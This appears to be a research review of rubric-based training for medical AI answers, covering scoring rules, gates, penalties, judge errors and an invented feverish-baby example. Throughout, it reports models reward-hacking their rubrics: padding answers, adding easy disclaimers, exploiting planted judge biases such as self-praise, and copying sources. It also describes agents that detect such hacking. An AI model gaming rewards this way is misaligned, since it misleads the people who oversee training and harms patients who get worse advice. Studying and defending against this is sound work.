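Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had too many requirements for content and too few prohibitions. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6 percent concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share met on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise was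 for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. But among answers to the same question, those that met more content criteria made more claims of every kind, without a higher proportion of false ones. The longer answers therefore contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

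On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5 percent of the weight concerns errors or unwanted content. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because the model never trained on them and the graders who gave that rating never saw them. Something about the questions must have made the difference.

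### Missing criteria or the wrong formula

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The two explanations call for different repairs. If the cause is faults that no criterion mentions, a developer should write more criteria and could keep the sum. But if the sum is the cause, easy points will still make up for serious failures even with better criteria.

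Existing results suggest that both are partly right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a criterion about staying on topic and switching from the sum to ProRubric each raised appropriateness about four fifths as much when the other was already in place as it did alone, so the two changes seem to address largely separate problems. With both changes, the model still scored 11 points lower than it did before training. ProRubric's failure clauses also cover faults that the criteria omit, but removing these clauses lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

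This evidence has two weaknesses besides the added criterion's resemblance to the test. Grouping changed the judge's task as well as the formula, because the judge gave one verdict per group instead of one per criterion. Judging errors may also explain some of the drop in appropriateness. On physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed many answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main test judge, failed. These disagreements rose from about a quarter of the verdicts before training to nearly half afterwards.

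A cleaner experiment, which neither team ran, would have one strong judge give a separate verdict on every criterion and a program combine the verdicts, either as a sum or in all-or-none groups. The researchers would run each version with the original rubrics and again with added criteria against false claims, needless tests and padding. Physicians who had not seen the rubrics would then compare the answers. If grouping helped with the original rubrics, the formula would be a cause, since the same judge would have given the verdicts in the same way. If the sum did as well as the groups with the added criteria, the criteria missing from the original rubrics would matter more.

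### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep summing the rubric's criteria into a reward but leave out a random share of them at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in one pass, so the method needs no extra compute.

Randomly dropping criteria during training is meant to make narrow tricks unreliable. Suppose each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped. One answer beats its group's average by 10 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. After dropout, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.6. Broad improvement therefore gives training a steadier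 signal. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition that their experiments do not prove.

GPT-4o-mini scored the models during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked them every 20 steps on questions from other sources. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

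The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the best score reached at any point in training without dropout.

| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
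| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, stopping training at the right moment would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Finding that moment takes regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per answer here. A developer who can afford occasional checks could use both methods. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

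Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of dropping out, all three disappear in only one step out of eight. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so the requirement disappears in half of the steps. It raised the stronger judge's scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes. Training that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, lower than the 28.2 for training with no remedy.

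### Rewriting the rubric during training

A developer can also change the criteria as the model finds ways around them. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu* for a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, another AI model compares the current answers and writes new criteria. Some reward useful material that the rubric had missed, and others penalize faults, including reward hacking. For example, if the model starts copying passages word for word from its sources to score well on citations, a new criterion can penalize the copying. The system then discards criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps a limited number on which the scores differ most.

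Training without the new criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. We would expect this if a fixed rubric becomes easier to exploit over time. But the tests also used rubrics, so they don't show whether graders without one would prefer the answers from the model trained with the new criteria.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises the wording of criteria between stages of training. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location," which a general remark about regional differences no longer satisfies. The system accepts a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel and keeps the original meaning. The judge also gives the answer three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence,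 and the system uses the lowest.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training. Most of that advantage disappears in a comparison with Dr. GRPO, an improved training algorithm. Gemma-e2b, the model with the largest gain, scored 51.6 percent with ordinary training, 70.8 with Dr. GRPO and 72.0 with MetaRubric. On HealthBench Hard, Dr. GRPO slightly outscored MetaRubric for one of the three models.

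Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model on the finished rubric without further revisions. It gained only 5 percent as much on HealthBench Hard as the model that had trained while the rubric was changing. They infer that revisions help most when they match the model's current mistakes. This is plausible but not firmly established, because each method was run only once. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

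### Signs of hacking in the training records

Regular checks by a panel are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the model what rubrics ask for. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judges' rewards kept rising almost to the end.

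This measure shows when a model has stopped learning to follow rubrics, but it can't detect faults that the rubrics omit. Under the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking while the panel's ratings of the answers without rubrics fell.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so they could tell when hacking began. In their testbed, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The table shows the training step at which a 4-billion-parameter model started exploiting each bonus.

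| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction-following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| A set format | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Hacking generally began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers, because training reinforced it along with the good work. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took much longer to start exploiting it. Once hacking began, the set format spread most slowly. When asked for that format, the model could produce it only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

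The biases also differed in how much they harmed the model's HealthBench score. Training with the unbiased judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It still rose slightly with each of the other two biases that the model exploited in medicine.

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training records, which include the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting and narrows down when this began. Across the six runs with hacking, its best version was off by an average of 20 steps from the reference starting point. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps, and simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. Every run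 in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Ordinary judges have several biases at once, many of them subtler than a bonus for self-praise, so hacking in ordinary training is probably harder to detect.

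## Designing a rubric for high-stakes answers

A developer writing a medical rubric can learn from hospitals only to the extent that models respond to scores the way hospitals do. Several of their responses look alike but often have different causes, and so need different remedies.

### How far the comparison holds

| Response to a score in health care | Nearest response in a trained model | Match |
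|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box after a brief remark about smoking | Naming a rubric item without using it | Close |
| Giving antibiotics before confirming pneumonia | Adding needless tests and unrequested advice | Partial |
| Letting unrewarded care fall behind its earlier trend | Failing criteria held out of training | Similar effect, different cause |
| Repeating a blood pressure reading until one passes | Repeating whatever misled the judge | Partial |
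| Excluding difficult patients | None, if the developer fixes the questions | Poor |

The first parallel is the closest. A ticked box in a patient's chart and a term mentioned in an AI answer both earn credit without evidence that anyone benefited.

Needless treatment is harder to detect in a hospital than in a model's answers, because the pneumonia measure left out the patients who got antibiotics they did not need. When a model recommends a needless test, the recommendation is in the rewarded answer itself, so a developer can find it by grading that answer on other criteria.

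Unrewarded work suffers with both doctors and models, because doctors have limited time and a model's training does nothing to protect good habits. Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed paying less for the measured task. Halving all of a model's rewards would change nothing under the usual training formula, which divides by the spread of the scores. The nearest equivalents are to stop training early or to penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior.

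Doctors also have reasons other than payment to do good work, and most British family practices treated more patients than full payment required. A model has only the tendencies it starts with, and training can erode them quickly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model trained on a weighted sum lost 20 points of appropriateness in its first 50 steps. By then it had produced about 25,600 answers, far more attempts than any clinic makes to learn what a payer will accept.

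Hospitals and models differ most in how they respond to targets that nobody has reached yet. A hospital manager can read an all-or-none standard, work out what is missing and reorganize the operating schedule, as English hospitals may have done for hip fractures. A model trained on such a standard learns nothing from it while all its answers fail. Clinical evidence is therefore a better guide to the kinds of gaming a rule encourages than to how fast the gaming will appear or whether a model can learn from the rule.

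### Three answers about a feverish baby

Suppose a parent writes that their seven-week-old has a temperature of 38.6°C and is feeding less than usual, and asks what medicine to give. Doctors treat a fever of 38°C or more in a baby under three months as urgent, because the baby can have a serious bacterial infection with few other signs. The parent needs to know that a doctor should see the baby now.

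The short answer gives this advice in its first sentence, explains why the baby's age matters and advises against giving medicine first. The long answer starts with the causes of fever and tips for comfort, and doesn't give the advice to go to the hospital until its ninth paragraph. The thorough answer opens like the short one, then covers the other points briefly. The answers are invented, and so are the criteria and weights below.

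| Criterion | Weight | Short | Long | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby now | 10 | met | met | met |
| 2. Gives that advice before anything else | 8 | met | not met | met |
| 3. Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | 4 | met | met | met |
| 4. Advises against fever medicine until a clinician agrees | 6 | met | met | met |
| 5. Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 6 | not met | met | met |
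| 6. Explains how to keep the baby comfortable on the way | 2 | not met | met | met |
| 7. Says what to tell the doctor | 2 | not met | met | met |
| 8. Describes tests the hospital may do | 2 | not met | met | met |
| Points, out of 40 | | 28 | 32 | 40 |

The next table shows the answers' scores under four rules. Under the third rule, criteria 1 and 2 are gates, so an answer that fails either scores zero. Under the fourth, the criteria form three all-or-none groups: the urgent decision (1 to 3, worth 22 points), safety until a doctor sees the baby (4 and 5, worth 12) and practical help (6 to 8, worth 6).

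| Rule | Short | Long | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All-or-none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate plus sum | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Groups | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Every rule ranks the thorough answer first, but the rules differ on the other two. The weighted sum ranks the long answer higher because its four extra criteria are worth 12 points, while putting the urgent advice first is worth only 8. All-or-none scoring gives the two answers the same score, even though a parent gets the right advice at once from the short answer and has to find it in the ninth paragraph of the long one. The gate ranks the short answer higher and separates the two most clearly. Scoring by groups also puts the short answer ahead, but only slightly, because the long answer makes up most of the difference in the two less important groups.

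A short answer is probably closest to what a doctor would write. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while model answers typically have 200 to 500.

A developer could also get the right order from a weighted sum by cutting criteria. Without criteria 6 to 8, which the parent did not ask about, the short answer scores 0.82 and the long one 0.76. So a bad ranking is partly due to the list of criteria, not just the formula. But a gate works no matter how many minor criteria someone adds later.

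Criteria can also distort a benchmark by requiring material that the question didn't request. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write criteria for interpreting real laboratory reports. Some criteria required the answer to state the rule it relied on and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the question asked only for an interpretation. Ten AI systems earned an average of 16.5 percent of the points for this step, compared with 36.6 percent for applying the evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable for a tool that clinicians use, but in training it would also reward a model for naming guidelines to a worried parent who only wanted the results explained.

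### The same answers with a fallible judge

The next table repeats the scores after one wrong verdict. Each cell gives the short, long and thorough answers' scores, in that order.

| Rule | Long answer wrongly credited on 2 | Thorough answer wrongly failed on 8 | Thorough answer wrongly failed on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 / 1 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.80 / 0.80 |
| All-or-none | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
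| Gate plus sum | 0.70 / 1 / 1 | 0.70 / 0 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0 / 0 |
| Groups | 0.55 / 1 / 1 | 0.55 / 0.45 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.45 / 0.45 |

If the judge overlooks where the urgent advice appears, the long answer gets full marks under every rule, because no formula can recover a distinction missing from the verdicts. A mistake about hospital tests matters much less, except under all-or-none scoring, where it gives a perfect answer the same failing score as the other two. If the judge is wrong about where the thorough answer places its advice, that answer loses 0.20 under the sum, 0.55 under the groups and its entire score under the gate.

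The stronger of Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges fails to credit about 11 percent of the criteria that answers meet and credits about 7 percent of those they do not. If a judge makes these errors independently, the average scores over many gradings are as follows.

| Rule | Short | Long | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| All-or-none | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
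| Gate plus sum | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Groups | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

On average, the gate still scores the short answer well above the long one, while the groups give them nearly the same score. But the gate wrongly gives the thorough answer zero in 21 percent of gradings and passes the long answer in 6 percent. Under all-or-none scoring, the perfect answer passes only 39 percent of the time. With 30 criteria, the number *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses for each medical case, the perfect answer would pass 3 percent of the time.

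### Which criteria to gate, and how many

The example leads to eight design choices, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Gate only failures that make an answer unacceptable | Argument alone, with precedents in both fields |
| Use one or two gates | Both |
| Penalize faults that the model commits | Both, though the AI results are mixed |
| Word a penalty as the fault itself | Argument alone |
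| Make conditions depend on the question | Clinical evidence |
| Split criteria joined by "and" | AI evidence, mostly indirect |
| Keep some criteria and judges out of training | Both |
| Give more partial credit in training than in grading | AI evidence, mixed |

A criterion should have a gate if a physician would reject any answer that failed it, whatever else the answer contained. Criteria 1 and 2 pass this test. The list of ambulance signs does not, because a parent already on the way to the hospital needs it less. Telling the parent to wait until morning would also justify a gate.

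Medical benchmarks already use gates of this kind. Zhao and colleagues give an answer no points if it makes any of the safety errors listed for that question. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) does the same for AI agents working with simulated emergency patients' records. The agents often met 10 of 11 criteria but scored zero because the one they failed concerned safety. *RUBAS* is less severe, penalizing only the group of criteria that contains the failed one, and Medicare's safety limit on hospital star ratings is milder still.

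None of these precedents, however, shows that a gate improves the answers a model learns to give. Lv and colleagues' hard gates did worse than a plain weighted sum, though they used many of them. Yu and colleagues changed several other things along with their gate, so their results don't isolate its effect. A developer who adopts a gate is relying mainly on the argument that high scores on other criteria should not make up for certain failures.

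The case for using only a few gates is stronger. With the error rates above, a perfect answer wrongly scores zero 11 percent of the time with one gate, 21 percent with two, 30 percent with three and 37 percent with four. Dent's benchmark has 515 safety criteria for 195 tasks, or between two and three per task. On tasks with many steps, agents typically met 40 to 60 percent of the criteria but almost never passed every safety criterion. Many of these failures were probably genuine, but the final score is a poor measure of how close an agent came. In sepsis care, more cases failed because of the fluid requirement than because of late antibiotics, so the extra requirements partly hid the most important one. With few gates, however, an answer can still make up for other serious failures. Large weights can reduce that risk but not remove it.

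A gate also needs a reliable verdict. For 44 criteria, Dent replaced the AI judge with a program that checked the log of the agent's actions. Their verdicts differed 63 times. In 46 of those cases, the judge had credited an action that did not appear in the log. Six of the 63 differences were on safety criteria, and the judge had made this same mistake in five of them.

Answers to a parent leave no log, but part of the check can still be mechanical. The judge could copy out the sentence that tells the parent to go to the hospital, and a program could confirm that the sentence is in the answer and starts within the first 300 characters. Yu and colleagues similarly have a model extract a value and a program check it. Their system wrongly credited 11.5 percent of responses that never stated a final answer, compared with 15.1 percent when a model did the whole job. On responses written to deceive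 the system, the rates were 18.0 and 21.2 percent. The check helps, but a model could still get past it, for example by learning to open every answer about a child with the same sentence, even when the child has a mild cold. The training questions should therefore include some for which the urgent advice would be wrong.

### Penalties

A rubric that only rewards good content has the same gap as the pneumonia target. In the fever example, an answer could meet all eight criteria and also recommend an herbal remedy, and no criterion would penalize that recommendation.

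AI experiments give mixed support. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding a criterion about staying on topic made answers more appropriate, but Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2 percent, with and without criteria about common mistakes. They suggest that AI-written penalties are too generic, because the AI writing them has to predict how a model will fail. Their test also mostly rewards completeness, so it may have missed some of the benefit.

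Dent's results point to the same difficulty. In ten extra tasks, the right response was to withhold a treatment. Agents met 92.9 percent of the criteria on these tasks, mostly by avoiding errors they had already learned to avoid in training. A model would learn little from training on criteria that nearly every answer meets. But in four of six attempts at one task, the agents ordered an insulin infusion for a patient with alcoholic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that doctors usually treat with fluids and sugar. A developer will probably get more from penalizing mistakes found in the model's own answers than from using a general list of dangers.

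*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful procedure from law and finance for setting the size of a penalty. Experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental," and then a number within that level's range. They could also penalize irrelevant material, such as a discussion of an unrelated section of the tax code. *WHBench* gives 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, while it deducts 1 point for poor formatting.

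But other points can offset a deduction. If the thorough answer also recommended ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at seven weeks, a 5-point penalty would lower its score from 1 to 0.88, still well above the short answer's 0.70. A fault that a physician would never accept therefore needs a gate rather than a deduction.

It is easy to word a penalty backward. *CLR-voyance* tells rubric writers to describe something a judge can find in the answer, such as mentioning the wrong medication, and then attach negative points. For the baby, a good penalty criterion is "Recommends ibuprofen." If it were worded "Avoids recommending ibuprofen," every safe answer would lose points.

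Gunjal and colleagues published two example rubrics that word their penalties in opposite ways. The medical rubric penalizes an answer that "does not mention" the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, which describes a fault. The penalty in the science rubric says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which describes good behavior. Both carry a weight of −1, so a judge that reads them literally would correctly penalize the fault in the medical answer but wrongly penalize a good science answer. If both weights were positive, the judge would correctly reward the good science answer but wrongly reward the fault in the medical one.

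*LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, instructs the judge that "met" means the fault is present, even if the criterion also mentions what a good answer would contain. No experiment in these sources compares the two wordings, and a capable judge may work out what the writer meant. But the safer wording has no downside, and a sign error would reward the fault throughout training.

### Conditions

A criterion can include a condition that depends on the question or on the answer. In "If the baby is under three months, says a doctor must see the baby now," the condition depends on the question, so the rubric writer can settle it before grading begins. If the question is about a seven-week-old, the condition holds, and the criterion should simply require the advice.

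The HealthBench message "My baby has a fever" does not give the baby's age. One of its two physician-written criteria accepts an answer that either asks for the missing information or gives advice for each likely situation. This is a good use of "or" because both are reasonable ways to help.

The criterion "If the answer recommends a medicine, gives a correct dose" is riskier because the model's answer determines whether it applies. Suppose this criterion is worth 6 points and counts as met when the answer mentions no medicine. The short answer then scores 34 out of 46, or 0.74. If it had recommended a medicine at the wrong dose, it would have scored 28 out of 46, or 0.61. Leaving the criterion out of the total when it does not apply gives the short answer 0.70, which is still higher than the score with a wrong dose.

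This is the closest thing in AI to excluding a patient, and the clinical evidence suggests caution, since family practices excluded somewhat more patients when it paid to do so. Leaving out medicines is right for this baby but would fail a parent who needs the dose for a healthy six-year-old. For that parent's question, the rubric should require the dose and add a separate penalty for a wrong one.

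The main difficulty with this approach is the work of deciding which conditions hold for each of thousands of questions. An AI model can do this, but it will sometimes be wrong. A wrong decision affects how every answer to that question is scored.

### Compound criteria

Published guides for rubric writers mostly agree that a criterion should test one thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends splitting most criteria that contain "and." *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats bundled criteria as a defect because graders cannot give partial credit for them consistently. Akyürek and colleagues also told their experts to test one thing per criterion, as did Zhao and colleagues.

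The guides base this advice more on experience than on experiments. The best evidence for it is Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that over a third of wrongly awarded credits involved criteria with several parts. The strongest evidence against it is that ProRubric, which has the judge give one verdict on a whole paragraph of requirements, did better than a weighted sum of separate criteria.

Separate verdicts with joint points, as suggested earlier for the ambulance criterion, would reconcile the two. But two verdicts give the judge two chances to fail a good answer. If each is wrong 11 percent of the time, the pair wrongly fails 21 percent of good answers, so a single verdict on the combined requirement would be better if it wrongly failed fewer than that. A developer can check which version works better by having physicians grade a few hundred answers and comparing the judge's mistakes under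 each.

Some criteria are better scored with partial credit than split into smaller ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends criteria that allow the verdicts "yes," "part" and "no." An answer that lists one of five signs that someone needs an ambulance could get "part." If the writer split this criterion into five, the signs could together outweigh the urgent decision unless the writer also divided the points.

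Splitting can also produce overlapping criteria. If the fever rubric had separate criteria for urgency, for going to the hospital and for not waiting at home, an answer could gain or lose all three rewards depending on whether it included a single sentence. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* advises removing the vaguer of two criteria when one contains the other. Zhao and colleagues do not let a rubric score the same medical claim twice.

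Each criterion must also make sense by itself, because some judges see only one at a time. In *Rubricon*'s finance example, a criterion about a price-to-earnings ratio of 22.2 is useless until it names the company and the year. "Mentions the correct threshold" has the same defect, so the criterion should give the threshold, as in "States that 38°C or more is a fever in a baby under three months."

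Experts can agree on what an answer should do and still disagree about whether it has done it. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid, but when two experts graded answers against the criteria, their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the experts and the best AI judges was about the same. Clear wording does not guarantee that graders will agree, so a developer should test the verdicts for a gate as well as its wording.

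### What to keep out of training

In both fields, a score can rise while something it doesn't measure stays the same or gets worse. The outside check was the number of deaths for the Premier program and hospital bills for nursing homes. For a model, criteria held out of training can serve as that check.

The ProRubric model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters and met the two physician-written criteria that the weighted-sum model's answer failed. That is still long, so a simple length limit might have rejected both answers. The held-out criteria were a more direct test of whether the referral was clear and urgent enough.

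It makes more sense to train on the requirement for clear, urgent advice and hold out a different way of checking it. If every criterion about such advice were held out, the model would not be rewarded for giving it. For the baby, the training rubric could contain criterion 2. Physicians who have not seen the rubric could read answers to new questions and say what they would do first if they were the parent. A judge from another company could grade the same answers, since a judge related to the training judge tends to miss the damage.

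This also avoids the overlap between training and test that weakened the evidence for the added criterion about staying on topic. The training judge applied that criterion imprecisely, too. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the judge had failed on this criterion and rated 52 percent of those verdicts unjustified.

A held-out test becomes less reliable if developers use it too often. Each time they keep the version of a model that scores best on it, they fit the model to the test a little more. Regularly replacing some of the questions and reviewers slows this, but physicians' time is expensive. A small panel reserved for final decisions may be more useful than a large one that developers consult every week.

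### Grading and training

The same scoring rule may not work well for both grading and training, because users need to know whether an answer is good enough, while training depends on which of a model's answers is better. Medical benchmarks already differ in their grading rules. Among those with scores reported in *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and adjusts for length, while PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Dent calculates both a strict pass rate and a reward with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8 percent of attempts and had an average reward of 0.63.

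In the baby example, a hard gate is sensible for grading, but in training it can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model puts the urgent advice first in only one answer out of 20, all eight answers in a set will fail the gate 66 percent of the time.

One solution is to halve the score of an answer that fails the gate. The long answer would then score 0.40, the highest score a failing answer can get. An answer that meets only criteria 1 and 2 scores 0.45, so every passing answer still scores higher than every failing one. Lv and colleagues' results support reduced credit over hard gates, but they did not test this rule. Dent also calls for comparing hard and soft gates before anyone trains on the *HealthCraft* reward.

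The objection to halving is serious. When every answer in a set fails the gate, the one that covers the most minor criteria scores highest, so early training could teach the model to pad its answers, which the gate should prevent. A developer could start with only criteria 1 to 4 and add the rest once the model usually passes the gate. The evidence on this is limited. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on essential criteria alone gave a slightly lower HealthBench score than training on all of them (34.9 against 37.2 percent), but they did not try adding the other criteria later, and HealthBench rewards the same completeness that those criteria teach.

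Training and grading can also call for different criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* suggests as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of a rubric's items. This is reasonable for training, where a criterion that every answer meets has no effect. In grading, a safety criterion should stay even if every current model meets it, because the next one might not. Similarly, a topped-out hospital measure is still useful because it can reveal a decline.

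The main evidence against using separate rules is that He and colleagues' model did best on an all-or-none test after training with an all-or-none reward. Wherever the reward and the final grade differ, the model can improve on one without improving on the other. Before training, a developer can look for the most damaging differences by writing a few answers like the three about the baby and scoring them with both the real judge and the proposed reward. If the long answer scores higher than the short one, training will probably produce more answers like it.
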